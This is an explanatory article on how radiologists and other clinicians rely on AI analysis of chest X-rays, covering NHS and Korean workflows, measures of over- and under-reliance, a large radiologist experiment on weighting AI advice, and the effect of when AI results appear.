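# How clinicians' reliance on AI analysis of chest X-rays varies with workflow, hospital department and career stage

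## How chest X-rays are read with AI and how reliance is measured

A chest X-ray is a flat image of the lungs, heart and ribs, which doctors request for problems ranging from a long-standing cough to a fall. It can be hard to read because structures at different depths overlap, so a rib or the heart can hide a small tumour. Many hospitals now use software that marks or scores possible disease on these images. The programs are neural networks, which learn to recognise disease from large collections of labelled X-rays. Their output is advice, and a doctor or another qualified reader makes the decision. Researchers use "reliance" to mean that the reader lets the software's output change or settle that decision.

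### From request to decision

When a patient arrives in an emergency department short of breath, a doctor may request a chest X-ray. A radiographer, the professional who takes X-rays, positions the patient, takes the image and checks that it is good enough to read. The image then goes into the hospital's picture archive, where the people treating the patient can open it. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) reports that hospitals in England took about 648,000 chest X-rays in March 2026. The median time from request to image was zero days, meaning that at least half of the patients had their X-ray on the day it was requested. Patients referred by a general practitioner, 27% of the total, waited a median of three days.

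A radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images) or, in Britain and some other countries, a radiographer with extra training in reporting writes the report later. In March 2026 the median wait for a chest X-ray report in England was two days, and 28% of chest X-rays were reported the same day. NHS England's *Diagnostic imaging reporting turnaround times* defines this wait, the turnaround time, as the time from the examination until a verified report is available to the clinician who asked for it. That guidance sets a maximum of four weeks, according to the Society of Radiographers, the radiographers' professional body and union in the UK.

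The monthly figures do not separate emergency patients from other patients. A patient who is struggling to breathe cannot wait two days for a report, so the emergency doctor often reads the image first and starts treatment based on that reading. In 2018 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals, warned that reporting delays could leave X-rays to clinicians without specialist training. The Society of Radiographers wants radiographers to give the emergency team a preliminary evaluation as a safety net when a definitive report is not immediately available. The first reader differs between departments, but two people with different training commonly read the same X-ray, and each may see the AI result.

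*Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (2023), by Shin, Lee and colleagues, describes the arrangement at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, which began running a commercial AI program on all adult chest X-rays in March 2020. Once the radiographer had verified an image, the system sent it to a processing server. The archive then fetched the result and put an overall abnormality score in the worklist, the queue from which doctors open images. A doctor who opened the X-ray could scroll down to a second copy, on which the program had outlined each suspicious area that scored at least 0.15 and labelled it with its score and an abbreviation for the type of finding. Grey shading, called a heat map, showed where the suspected abnormality lay. A hospital could read such a score as the chance that the patient has the disease only after comparing scores with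 what patients turned out to have.

English hospitals have mostly planned a stricter order, in which the reviewer independently assesses the image before opening the AI report. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, evaluated a national programme that paid for chest AI in 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. In the pathway they describe, the software analyses the image and produces a report. The human reviewer looks at the image, reaches a decision, and only then compares it with the AI report, and staff were trained to work in this order. If the decision and the report differ, a local procedure for discrepancies applies. The patient goes on to a cancer clinic or an urgent review, returns to the referring doctor, or goes home.

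AI can be used as a second reader, with its result shown only after the doctor's initial reading, or concurrently, with its result visible from the start. This timing affects how far doctors follow the AI. The Korean system allowed either approach, since doctors could scroll to the AI image whenever they wished.

### What the software detects and how widely hospitals use it

The Korean hospital's first version of the program detected nodules (small round spots that may be cancer), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A pneumothorax can be an emergency, and readers easily miss a small one. The version that replaced it in March 2021 also detected fluid around the lung, partial lung collapse, scarring, calcium deposits, an enlarged heart and free air in the abdomen.

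Ramsay and colleagues studied ten regional hospital networks in England, nine buying AI for chest X-rays and one for chest CT. Nine of the ten networks wanted help with signs of lung cancer, and six wanted help with other conditions such as chest infection, tuberculosis or pneumothorax. Five wanted the software to check the position of feeding and breathing tubes, because a feeding tube that ends in the lung can kill. Eight also planned to use the software for triage, in which the AI result decides which X-rays staff read first.

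NHS England aimed to have the tools working in December 2023, but the first trusts did not switch them on until April 2024, and 24 of the 66 had done so by November 2024. By June 2026, according to the UK government's announcement *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, half of England's trusts had AI for chest X-rays, and the government promised it to the rest by 2029. The potential volume is about 8 million chest X-rays a year, based on NHS England's monthly counts for the year to March 2026. One supplier, Harrison.ai, states in *From Pilot to National Infrastructure* that its chest X-ray program is in clinical use in more than 58 NHS trusts and health boards, which together have over 150 hospitals.

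Figures for radiology as a whole are higher, but they cover every kind of scan. The heads of all UK radiology departments sent in returns from September 2025 for the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The college's summary, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains*, reports that 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier, with 58% using it to pick out features on scans. Use is more uneven outside Britain. HealthManagement (2025) reported that about half of the organisations in an international survey routinely used imaging AI, with chest X-rays among the common applications. Philips, which makes imaging equipment, surveyed members of AHRA, a US association of imaging managers. Only 13% described themselves as early adopters who used AI broadly, and most were still running pilots or evaluating products.

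Some products write text as well as producing marks and scores. In the UK census, 11% of departments used AI to draft reports, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. Aidoc's First Read program drafts complete reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. The company still described it as investigational on 30 November 2026, in an announcement Imaging Technology News published as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*. Nearly all the research on reliance concerns the older outputs, marks and scores.

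Even in a hospital that has the software, many doctors may seldom use it. At Yongin Severance, where the AI result was one scroll away on every adult chest X-ray, radiologists estimated that they consulted it for 83% of the chest X-rays they used in a day. Other doctors' estimates averaged 46% and spanned nearly the full range from 0% to 100%.

### Reliance and agreement

Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to accept correct advice from an AI and reject incorrect advice. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. For example, a fold of skin on a chest X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A doctor over-relies on the AI if they had seen nothing wrong but accept its marking of a skin fold as a pneumothorax.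 They under-rely on it if the AI marks a real pneumothorax and they dismiss it as a skin fold.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the reader acts on a false alert, and errors of omission, in which the reader misses something because the machine did not flag it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes omissions as critical in imaging because, without an alert, nobody has a cue to look again. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workloads. It separately lists automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially one that is seldom wrong. A single wrongly accepted mark is an instance of over-reliance, but evidence of automation bias requires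 a pattern across many cases.

The number of times doctors and the AI agree is easy to count, but on its own it is close to useless as a measure of reliance. In an invented example, a doctor reads 100 chest X-rays without help and decides whether each shows disease, while the AI analyses the same images separately. They give the same answer on 77, with both right on 72 and both wrong on five. The doctor did not rely on the AI for any of these answers, since two competent readers agree most of the time simply because they are looking at the same lungs.

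A doctor can also be influenced by the AI and still make a decision that contradicts it. For example, a doctor who thinks cancer is 60% likely may lower that estimate to 30% after seeing a low AI score, but still order the CT scan they would have ordered anyway. To detect reliance, a researcher needs to know what the reader would have concluded without the AI, which means either recording an answer before the AI result appears or collecting readings of the same images from people who never see it.

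### Two measures

Where readers state a probability, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia, the AI estimates 80%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The doctor has moved 30 of the 60 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the AI changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means that the doctor adopted its estimate. Values outside that range also occur, as when a doctor reacts to the AI's 80% by dropping from 20% to 10%, which gives a weight of about −0.17.

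The formula fails when the doctor and the AI start from the same estimate, because it divides by zero. It gives erratic results when their estimates are close. For example, if a doctor starts at 50%, sees an AI estimate of 52% and moves to 56%, the weight is 3. Researchers have to exclude or cap such cases, so an average weight mostly describes how doctors behave when they and the AI clearly disagree. The weight also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to move, since moving halfway towards a wrong estimate gives the same 0.5 as moving halfway towards a right one.

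With yes-or-no readings, a doctor who disagrees with the AI can only stay or switch. The weight is then 0 or 1 in each case, and its average is simply the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the doctor goes over to the AI's answer. Sorting the disagreements by who was right gives a measure of benefit:

net change in correct readings = (doctor wrong, AI right) × switch rate − (doctor right, AI wrong) × switch rate

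Each bracket stands for a number of X-rays and has its own switch rate. In the invented set of 100 X-rays, the doctor and the AI disagreed on 23. Suppose the AI was right on 15 of these, and the doctor switched to the AI's answer on 60% of them. Suppose also that the doctor was right at first on the other eight but switched on half.

| Before the doctor sees the AI result | X-rays | Doctor switches | Correct at the end |
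|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 13 | 85 |

After seeing the AI's answers, the doctor corrected nine wrong readings but changed four correct ones to wrong, which raised the number of correct readings from 80 to 85. The AI alone got 87 right, so this doctor would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers, even though over-reliance would have doubled from four cases to eight. A doctor who always knew when to switch would have got 95 right. This doctor fell ten short of that, six because of under-reliance and four because of over-reliance.

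Net change counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, although they matter differently to patients. Studies therefore usually also report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader correctly calls positive, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly calls negative. Many also give the AUC, a score for how well a reader ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing these figures with and without AI shows whether readers got better, but not how many of their answers changed for the better and how many for the worse.

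### How the reference standard alters the result

Net change, over-reliance and under-reliance are all measured against a reference standard, which is the diagnosis that researchers treat as correct when they score readings. It may come from a CT scan or a panel of experts, and it can be wrong. Suppose a second panel reviews the 15 invented X-rays on which the AI was right and the doctor wrong, and reverses the verdict on five of them, including three on which the doctor had switched to the AI's answer. The AI has now led to six corrections and seven spoiled readings, so the net change goes from a gain of five to a loss of one, even though the doctor's answers are the same.

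Baltay and colleagues found a shift of this kind in real data, although they didn't study clinicians or chest X-rays. Fifty-one Hungarian secondary-school students, aged 15 to 18 and without medical training, judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the wearing away of a joint. In this crossover study, every student did the task both with and without AI, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI session, the students gave a first answer, saw the program's verdict with a confidence figure and a heat map, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the images so that the program's verdicts would match the labels in the public source collection for 35 of the 50.

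A radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels. They placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade, neither clearly healthy nor clearly arthritic, and found arthritis in five knees that the collection listed as healthy. Baltay and colleagues scored the students' answers against both sets of labels. They counted a final answer as over-reliance if it matched a wrong AI verdict, and reported over-reliance as a share of all decisions. The table also gives a stricter figure calculated from their counts, the share of the AI's errors that the students ended up agreeing with.

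| Labels | Images | AI wrong on | Over-reliance, share of all decisions | Share of AI errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all 50 | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| Original | 27 clear ones | 7 | 11.4% | 44% |
| Radiologists' | 27 clear ones | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |
| Radiologists', doubtful counted as healthy | all 50 | 15 | 13.9% | 46% |
| Radiologists', doubtful counted as arthritic | all 50 | 20 | 20.9% | 52% |

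Over-reliance halved, from 15.6% to 7.8%, but only part of that fall came from better labels. Excluding the doubtful images lowered it to 11.4%, and relabelling five of the remaining 27 lowered it to 7.8%. If the doubtful images are kept and labelled arthritic, over-reliance rises above 15.6%. The measured benefit of the AI also depended on the images and labels used. Under the original labels, the AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant increase. On the 27 clear images, under the radiologists' labels, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

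The new labels may not be fully reliable either. Before the three graders met to settle their differences, they agreed only slightly better than chance on the full five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that two sets of expert labels led to different conclusions about the same behaviour.

Because the students answered before seeing the AI result, the same data show how far agreement can overstate deference. Under the original labels, their final answers matched a wrong AI verdict about 398 times in 2,550 decisions, but only 59 answers changed from right to wrong after the AI result appeared. In at least 339 cases, then, the student had already made the same mistake unaided. The AI may have done some harm in those cases by confirming an error that the student would otherwise have reconsidered, but it did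 not cause the original error. Another 184 answers changed from wrong to right, for a net gain of 125 correct answers, or 4.9 percentage points. These percentages come from untrained teenagers looking at images of knees, but the same calculation applies to any reader and any image, including the many chest X-rays on which a faint shadow may or may not be disease.

### What each type of study can show

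Much of what researchers know about reliance comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images, usually with and without AI. The researcher has a reference diagnosis for every image, controls what the AI displays and can record an answer before and after it. But these sets often contain far more disease than an ordinary day's list, a wrong answer harms nobody, and the readers know that someone is scoring them. Surveys reach doctors in their daily work and can identify motives, such as the wish to avoid missing something, which three-quarters of respondents at Yongin Severance gave as a reason for consulting the AI. But they depend on memory, and their results can be misreported. Shin and colleagues asked doctors to mark on a slider from 0 to 100 the extent to which they changed their readings after looking at the AI. The averages were about 21 for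 clinicians and 16 for radiologists, but the abstract presents them as the percentages of doctors who changed their readings. Only 13 radiologists answered. Hospital records cover large numbers of real patients and can show how long reports took and which further scans doctors ordered. They seldom contain the reading that a doctor would have given without the AI, many patients never have the CT scan that would settle the diagnosis, and a change that follows the arrival of the software may be due to new staff or a quieter winter. In its announcement, the UK government credits chest AI with cutting the time to analyse scans to an average of four days, from eight for the most complex cases, but this measures speed rather than reliance. Usage logs can establish that a radiologist opened the AI result, but not that it changed the radiologist's mind. Some researchers combine methods, as in a study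 described by Lynn Antonopoulos in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America, which combined data on AI use with a survey of radiologists.

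## How doctors combine the AI's estimate with their own judgment

The weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves toward the AI's estimate, but not whether that shift was the right size. A doctor can use probability theory to calculate the right size if they know how strong each source of evidence is and how much the two overlap.

### The ideal combination

The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that a patient has a disease divided by the chance that they do not. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio. If a certain kind of shadow appears four times as often in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

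posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the doctor's evidence × likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the posterior odds are the odds after both the doctor and the AI have read it. Suppose that 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, the doctor sees a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the AI's score also has a likelihood ratio of 4. The doctor's reading raises the odds from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%. The AI's score then raises them to 16/9, a probability of 64%.

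This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the diagnosis, which means that knowing what the doctor saw doesn't help predict the AI's score, either among patients with pneumonia or among patients without it. This is rarely true when a doctor and an AI analyse the same image. Both may mistake an old scar for pneumonia or miss pneumonia hidden behind the heart. If the AI is only responding to the shadow that the doctor has already seen, its score adds no information and the correct probability stays at about 31%. If the evidence partly overlaps, the correct probability lies between 31% and the result of the multiplication. For example, it is 47% if the score still has a likelihood ratio of 2 after the doctor's evidence is taken into account.

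When the doctor and the AI rely on some of the same evidence, that overlap can change whether the AI's score should raise or lower the doctor's estimate. Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance of a disease that 10% of patients have. Taken alone, that score is a reason to raise the estimate. But if the doctor has seen a dense, obvious shadow, and X-rays with such shadows usually score about 80% when the disease is real, a score of 20% is a reason to lower it.

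### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how far radiologists depart from this ideal. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. About 14% were based in the United States, and about 60% had used radiology AI before. The study used 324 X-rays from past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system, none of whom had an earlier X-ray for comparison. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It analyses only the image and gives a probability for each finding.

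Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Beforehand, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, looked at 50 sample X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. For each finding, they set a probability on a slider and, unless they had ruled the finding out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

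The reference standard came from five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who read every X-ray with its clinical history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the five experts' average probability was above 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues divided the participants among three designs because no single design could both rule out memory effects and show how a radiologist changed their mind about a particular patient.

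| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition, no patient seen twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it |

Design 2 works only if the radiologists forget the AI predictions they saw in earlier sessions. They apparently did, since their answers moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. In Design 3, some of the change in the radiologists' answers may come from taking a second look at the X-ray rather than from the AI.

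The researchers paid the companies $7.50 to $13 per patient and offered a random subset of the radiologists in Designs 1 and 3 the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy. The staff of VinMec, the Vietnamese hospital group that supplied the readers for Design 2, took part unpaid. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the results, because the bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy and the participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first reported the same X-rays.

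The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something such as fluid or pus replaces air in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. On these, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's own had an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

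Seeing the AI's estimates shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.18 if everyone moved the same fraction of the way toward the AI's estimate. But the radiologists' answers came no closer to the experts' verdicts. Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability and the verdict, so giving 30% for an absent finding counted as an error of 30 percentage points. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 22.6 points. Adding the AI raised it by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, while adding the clinical history lowered it by 0.9 points. Radiologists also took about 4% longer per reading with the AI.

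The AI's gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average. It reduced errors when it gave a probability close to zero and increased them when its probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure without the AI became more accurate with it, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent became less accurate. On average, 48% of the radiologists improved.

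Some of these results depend on who supplies the reference standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai verdicts with the pooled answers of other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Across several alternative standards, the average effect of the AI ranged from a 0.6-point improvement to a 1.9-point worsening, so the evidence that the AI gave no large benefit is stronger than the evidence that it outperformed radiologists. The benefit of clinical history disappeared when the reference came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. That standard cannot reflect information found only in the notes, whereas the Mount Sinai standard may be biased towards readers who saw the same notes as the experts. Neither standard can show how much the history helped radiologists find real disease.

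In an earlier version with the same title (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), the AI ranked above almost two-thirds of the 180 radiologists. The main conclusions have not changed since.

### Underweighting and double counting

To explain why an accurate AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule that allows for mistakes:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(doctor's own odds)

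The doctor's own odds are the odds they would give without the AI, b is the weight they put on the AI's evidence, and d is the weight they put on their own odds. For an ideal doctor, both weights are 1 and the AI's likelihood ratio accounts for what the doctor has already seen. Doctors can instead give the AI less weight than their own judgment (b smaller than d), which the researchers call automation neglect. They can also treat the AI's evidence as independent when it overlaps with their own, and so count the same evidence twice.

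The radiologists discounted the AI's evidence and ignored its overlap with their own. Using Designs 2 and 3, in which the same person read the same X-ray with and without AI, the researchers estimated b, the weight on the AI's evidence, at 0.26 and d, the weight on the radiologist's own assessment, at 0.88. A model in which radiologists ignored the overlap fitted the data far better than models in which they allowed for it. In the pneumonia example, a doctor with these weights would treat the AI's likelihood ratio of 4 as if it were about 1.4 and arrive at a 41% probability of pneumonia. That is too low if the AI's evidence is independent (the correct figure is then 64%) and too high if the AI only repeats what the doctor saw (31%).

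Underweighting alone loses part of the benefit but does no harm. A doctor who gives full weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, an ideal reader would have made the same change. Double counting can make a doctor adjust too far or in the wrong direction, as with the obvious shadow that scores only 20%. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the doctor's adjustment, and compared the actual change in error with the change for an ideal reader.

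| Adjustment if the doctor ignores overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error, points | Ideal reader's change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Error rose by about 0.2 points on average across all readings, because small increases on three-quarters of them slightly outweighed a large decrease on the rest. The ideal reader's error would have fallen by nearly 8 points.

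The evidence for double counting is firmer than the estimate of underweighting. People who move a slider to 80% are not necessarily right 80% of the time. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for this, the weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist, but the model with double counting still fitted best. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study the same error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their theory, whether the AI helps or impairs a person who double counts depends on how capable the AI is and how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's.

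### The Collab-CXR dataset

Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) released the readings from all three designs as Collab-CXR, which they describe in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. The dataset contains the probabilities that the 227 radiologists gave for 104 possible findings on the 324 cases, and information about the radiologists and how they worked. The findings form a hierarchy, from broad categories such as airspace opacity down to specific diagnoses such as bacterial pneumonia.

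Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data with different measures, converting 314,400 of the probabilities into yes-or-no answers. These covered 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction. Radiologists agreed with the expert panel on 90.09% of the answers without AI and 90.61% with it. Both figures are high partly because most findings are absent in most patients. Martin also studied whether skill and self-knowledge together predict which radiologists benefit from AI, whereas Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, focused on how well radiologists performed without AI.

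### Dividing X-rays between AI and doctor

If doctors combine the AI's estimate with their own judgment badly, it may be better to use only one of them. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists benefited from the AI mainly when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and on those X-rays the AI alone did even better. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing it. The researchers therefore worked out, for each level of the AI's score, whether the decision was best left to the AI, a radiologist alone or a radiologist using the AI.

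Their calculation for airspace opacity weighs the cost of errors against the cost of a radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient. They count a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more of the uncertain cases, until they are involved in 51% of all cases, usually without AI. This division would produce fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case, and would save about $4.90 per patient in their time.

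A radiologist who used the AI without mistakes would work with it far more often. Even if a missed finding is assumed to cost $10,000, the best policy for such a radiologist would leave only 21% of cases to the AI alone. The argument for having doctors and AI work separately therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make when using AI, and training that corrected those mistakes would weaken it.

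Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and co-author of the Collab-CXR paper, argues that an AI shouldn't replace doctors just because it is more accurate. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans when radiologists find 90%, and says a radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the tool missed. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules. Misses on the same image are probably related, which makes the real benefit smaller, but the rise in AUC from 0.85 to 0.88 in the X-ray experiment supports Langlotz's point that the two together hold more information than the AI alone. However, radiologists who saw the AI's estimates didn't achieve that gain.

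Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation deals with only one finding at a time, which is a problem in practice. The AI may confidently rule out an opacity on an X-ray but give an uncertain score for a fracture, so a doctor still has to open the image. The AI's relative skill also varied by finding, and for pneumothorax it outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. An AI that decides alone, as some products now do when they clear X-rays as normal, must be reliable on everything that matters in the image.

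Doctors might also behave differently if they received only the X-rays that were difficult for the AI. They might expect more disease or take more care. The researchers can't tell which, because they calculated the effects of dividing the X-rays this way from existing readings instead of testing it.

An independent reanalysis partly supports the proposal. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, trained a program on the Design 1 readings to choose among the AI alone, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist with AI for each X-ray. When human time was free, the best fixed rule was to use a radiologist with AI every time, which gives no support to withholding AI results from doctors. The program beat that rule by 0.025 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. As the price of human time rose, the program sent more cases to the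 AI alone, and eventually all of them. The test used only 65 X-rays, so small differences between the options may be due to chance.

Two of the original researchers later tested a division of labour directly, though not with X-rays or doctors. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had online participants judge whether factual statements were true. They first measured how often participants were right after seeing each level of AI confidence. In a hypothetical example, if the AI is right on 95% of the statements it is 95% sure about, and people who see that figure are right on only 88%, letting the AI decide is better. The researchers used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested all five in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

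The best policy automated the cases on which the AI was confident and gave the rest to people, along with the AI's estimate. Showing people that estimate added almost nothing, much as in the X-ray study. However, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky explain differently why people moved too little toward the AI. Their participants responded appropriately to the AI's estimates but were overconfident in their own judgments. If that is also true of radiologists, showing them their own errors would help more than telling them more about the AI's accuracy.

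Doctors may also change how they use AI as they gain experience with it. Participants in the X-ray experiment made between 60 and 240 readings each. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. These were CT scans rather than X-rays, and changes in the patients or the software may account for part of the fall. Still, the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated may not describe doctors who have used a system every day for a year.

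### The age of the AI model

CheXpert dates from 2019, so its accuracy doesn't show how accurate the best current systems are. The finding that it outperformed 78% of radiologists and the estimate that doctors should handle up to 51% of cases both apply to that model. With a more accurate AI, doctors would lose more accuracy by underweighting its estimates, and the AI should probably decide a larger share of cases alone. For fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, replaced GPT-4o, the 2024 model in their experiment. The best policy still gave people a substantial share of the cases, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, and was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

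CheXpert also gives a separate number for each finding, which a doctor can weigh against their own estimate, while newer systems can draft the whole report. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited drafts from one such system, Janus-Pro-CXR, while others wrote reports for the same patients unaided. At least three of the expert evaluators preferred the AI-assisted report for 52.7% of patients. A draft combines many judgments, often without probabilities, so researchers cannot calculate b and d from it in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions extend to generative AI.

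Doctors will probably still risk double counting evidence with newer models, because any AI that analyses the same X-ray as the doctor uses some of the same evidence. An AI that also used the clinical notes would have more evidence in common with the doctor, including some that only the doctor had in this experiment.

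## When the AI result appears in the workflow

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and counted some of it twice. How far doctors follow an AI may also depend on when they see its result. The result can appear before the doctor opens the image, alongside it, or after an initial reading. It can also move an X-ray up the queue or arrive as a draft report for the doctor to edit.

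### AI first

At Yongin Severance Hospital, doctors can see the AI's score in the worklist before they open the X-ray. A doctor who sees a score of 3% expects a healthy chest and may search the image less thoroughly and miss disease, an error of omission. A doctor who sees a high score looks for disease and may mistake a harmless shadow for it, an error of commission.

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, followed 11 radiologists at one hospital for four months in 2021. The radiologists saw the AI results in the archive for two of those months but not for the other two. Across 18,680 X-rays, the average reading time was 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 seconds without. Nearly all the time saved was on X-rays where the AI detected nothing, which took 10.8 seconds to read with the AI result visible and 13.1 seconds without.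 X-rays with an AI finding took about 18.5 seconds whether or not the radiologists could see the result.

Part of the time saved may come from the choice of cases. The AI detected an abnormality on 44.5% of the X-rays radiologists read in the months without AI, but on only 37.4% in the months with it. Shin and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the scores to pick easy X-rays from the worklist, although they couldn't check this. They also didn't measure accuracy, so radiologists may have saved two seconds on an unmarked X-ray because they were rightly reassured or because they searched less carefully. In a study they cite, which used an earlier version of the software at health screening centres, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds.

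AI can also replace the first of two human readers. In some Japanese lung cancer screening, two doctors read every X-ray. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three AI models on 1,847 past examinations that this double reading had identified as suspicious. The models detected between 62.5% and 77.3% of the abnormalities, compared with 59.3% for the first human readers. But the second readers had worked with a colleague's reading and never saw the AI's, so the detection rates don't show whether they would defer more to an AI or to a colleague. The test also excluded any cancer that both doctors had missed.

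### Concurrent reading

An AI mark visible from the start can draw the doctor's attention to a nodule behind a rib that they would have missed. It can also lead the doctor to accept a false finding, or to stop searching once they have checked the marked areas.

AI can make reading chest X-rays faster without making it more accurate. Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial systems in a study published in *Academic Radiology* in 2026. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read 1,861 X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read the cases once without AI and once with each system, in random order, with sessions 14 days apart. They looked for five types of abnormality, including pneumothorax, nodules and fluid around the lungs.

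Three of the five radiologists were significantly faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four reported greater confidence. None of the systems consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and fluid, several combinations of radiologist and system were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives. These errors fit the researchers' concern about automation bias, since the same radiologists made fewer of them without AI.

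However, some of the apparent false positives may have been real abnormalities. The reference standard was the original clinical report, supplemented by CT where available. If the first doctor had missed a small nodule and the patient never had a CT, a radiologist who found it with the AI's help would have been marked wrong. The study also covered 20 combinations of radiologist and system and five types of abnormality, so a few differences could have arisen by chance.

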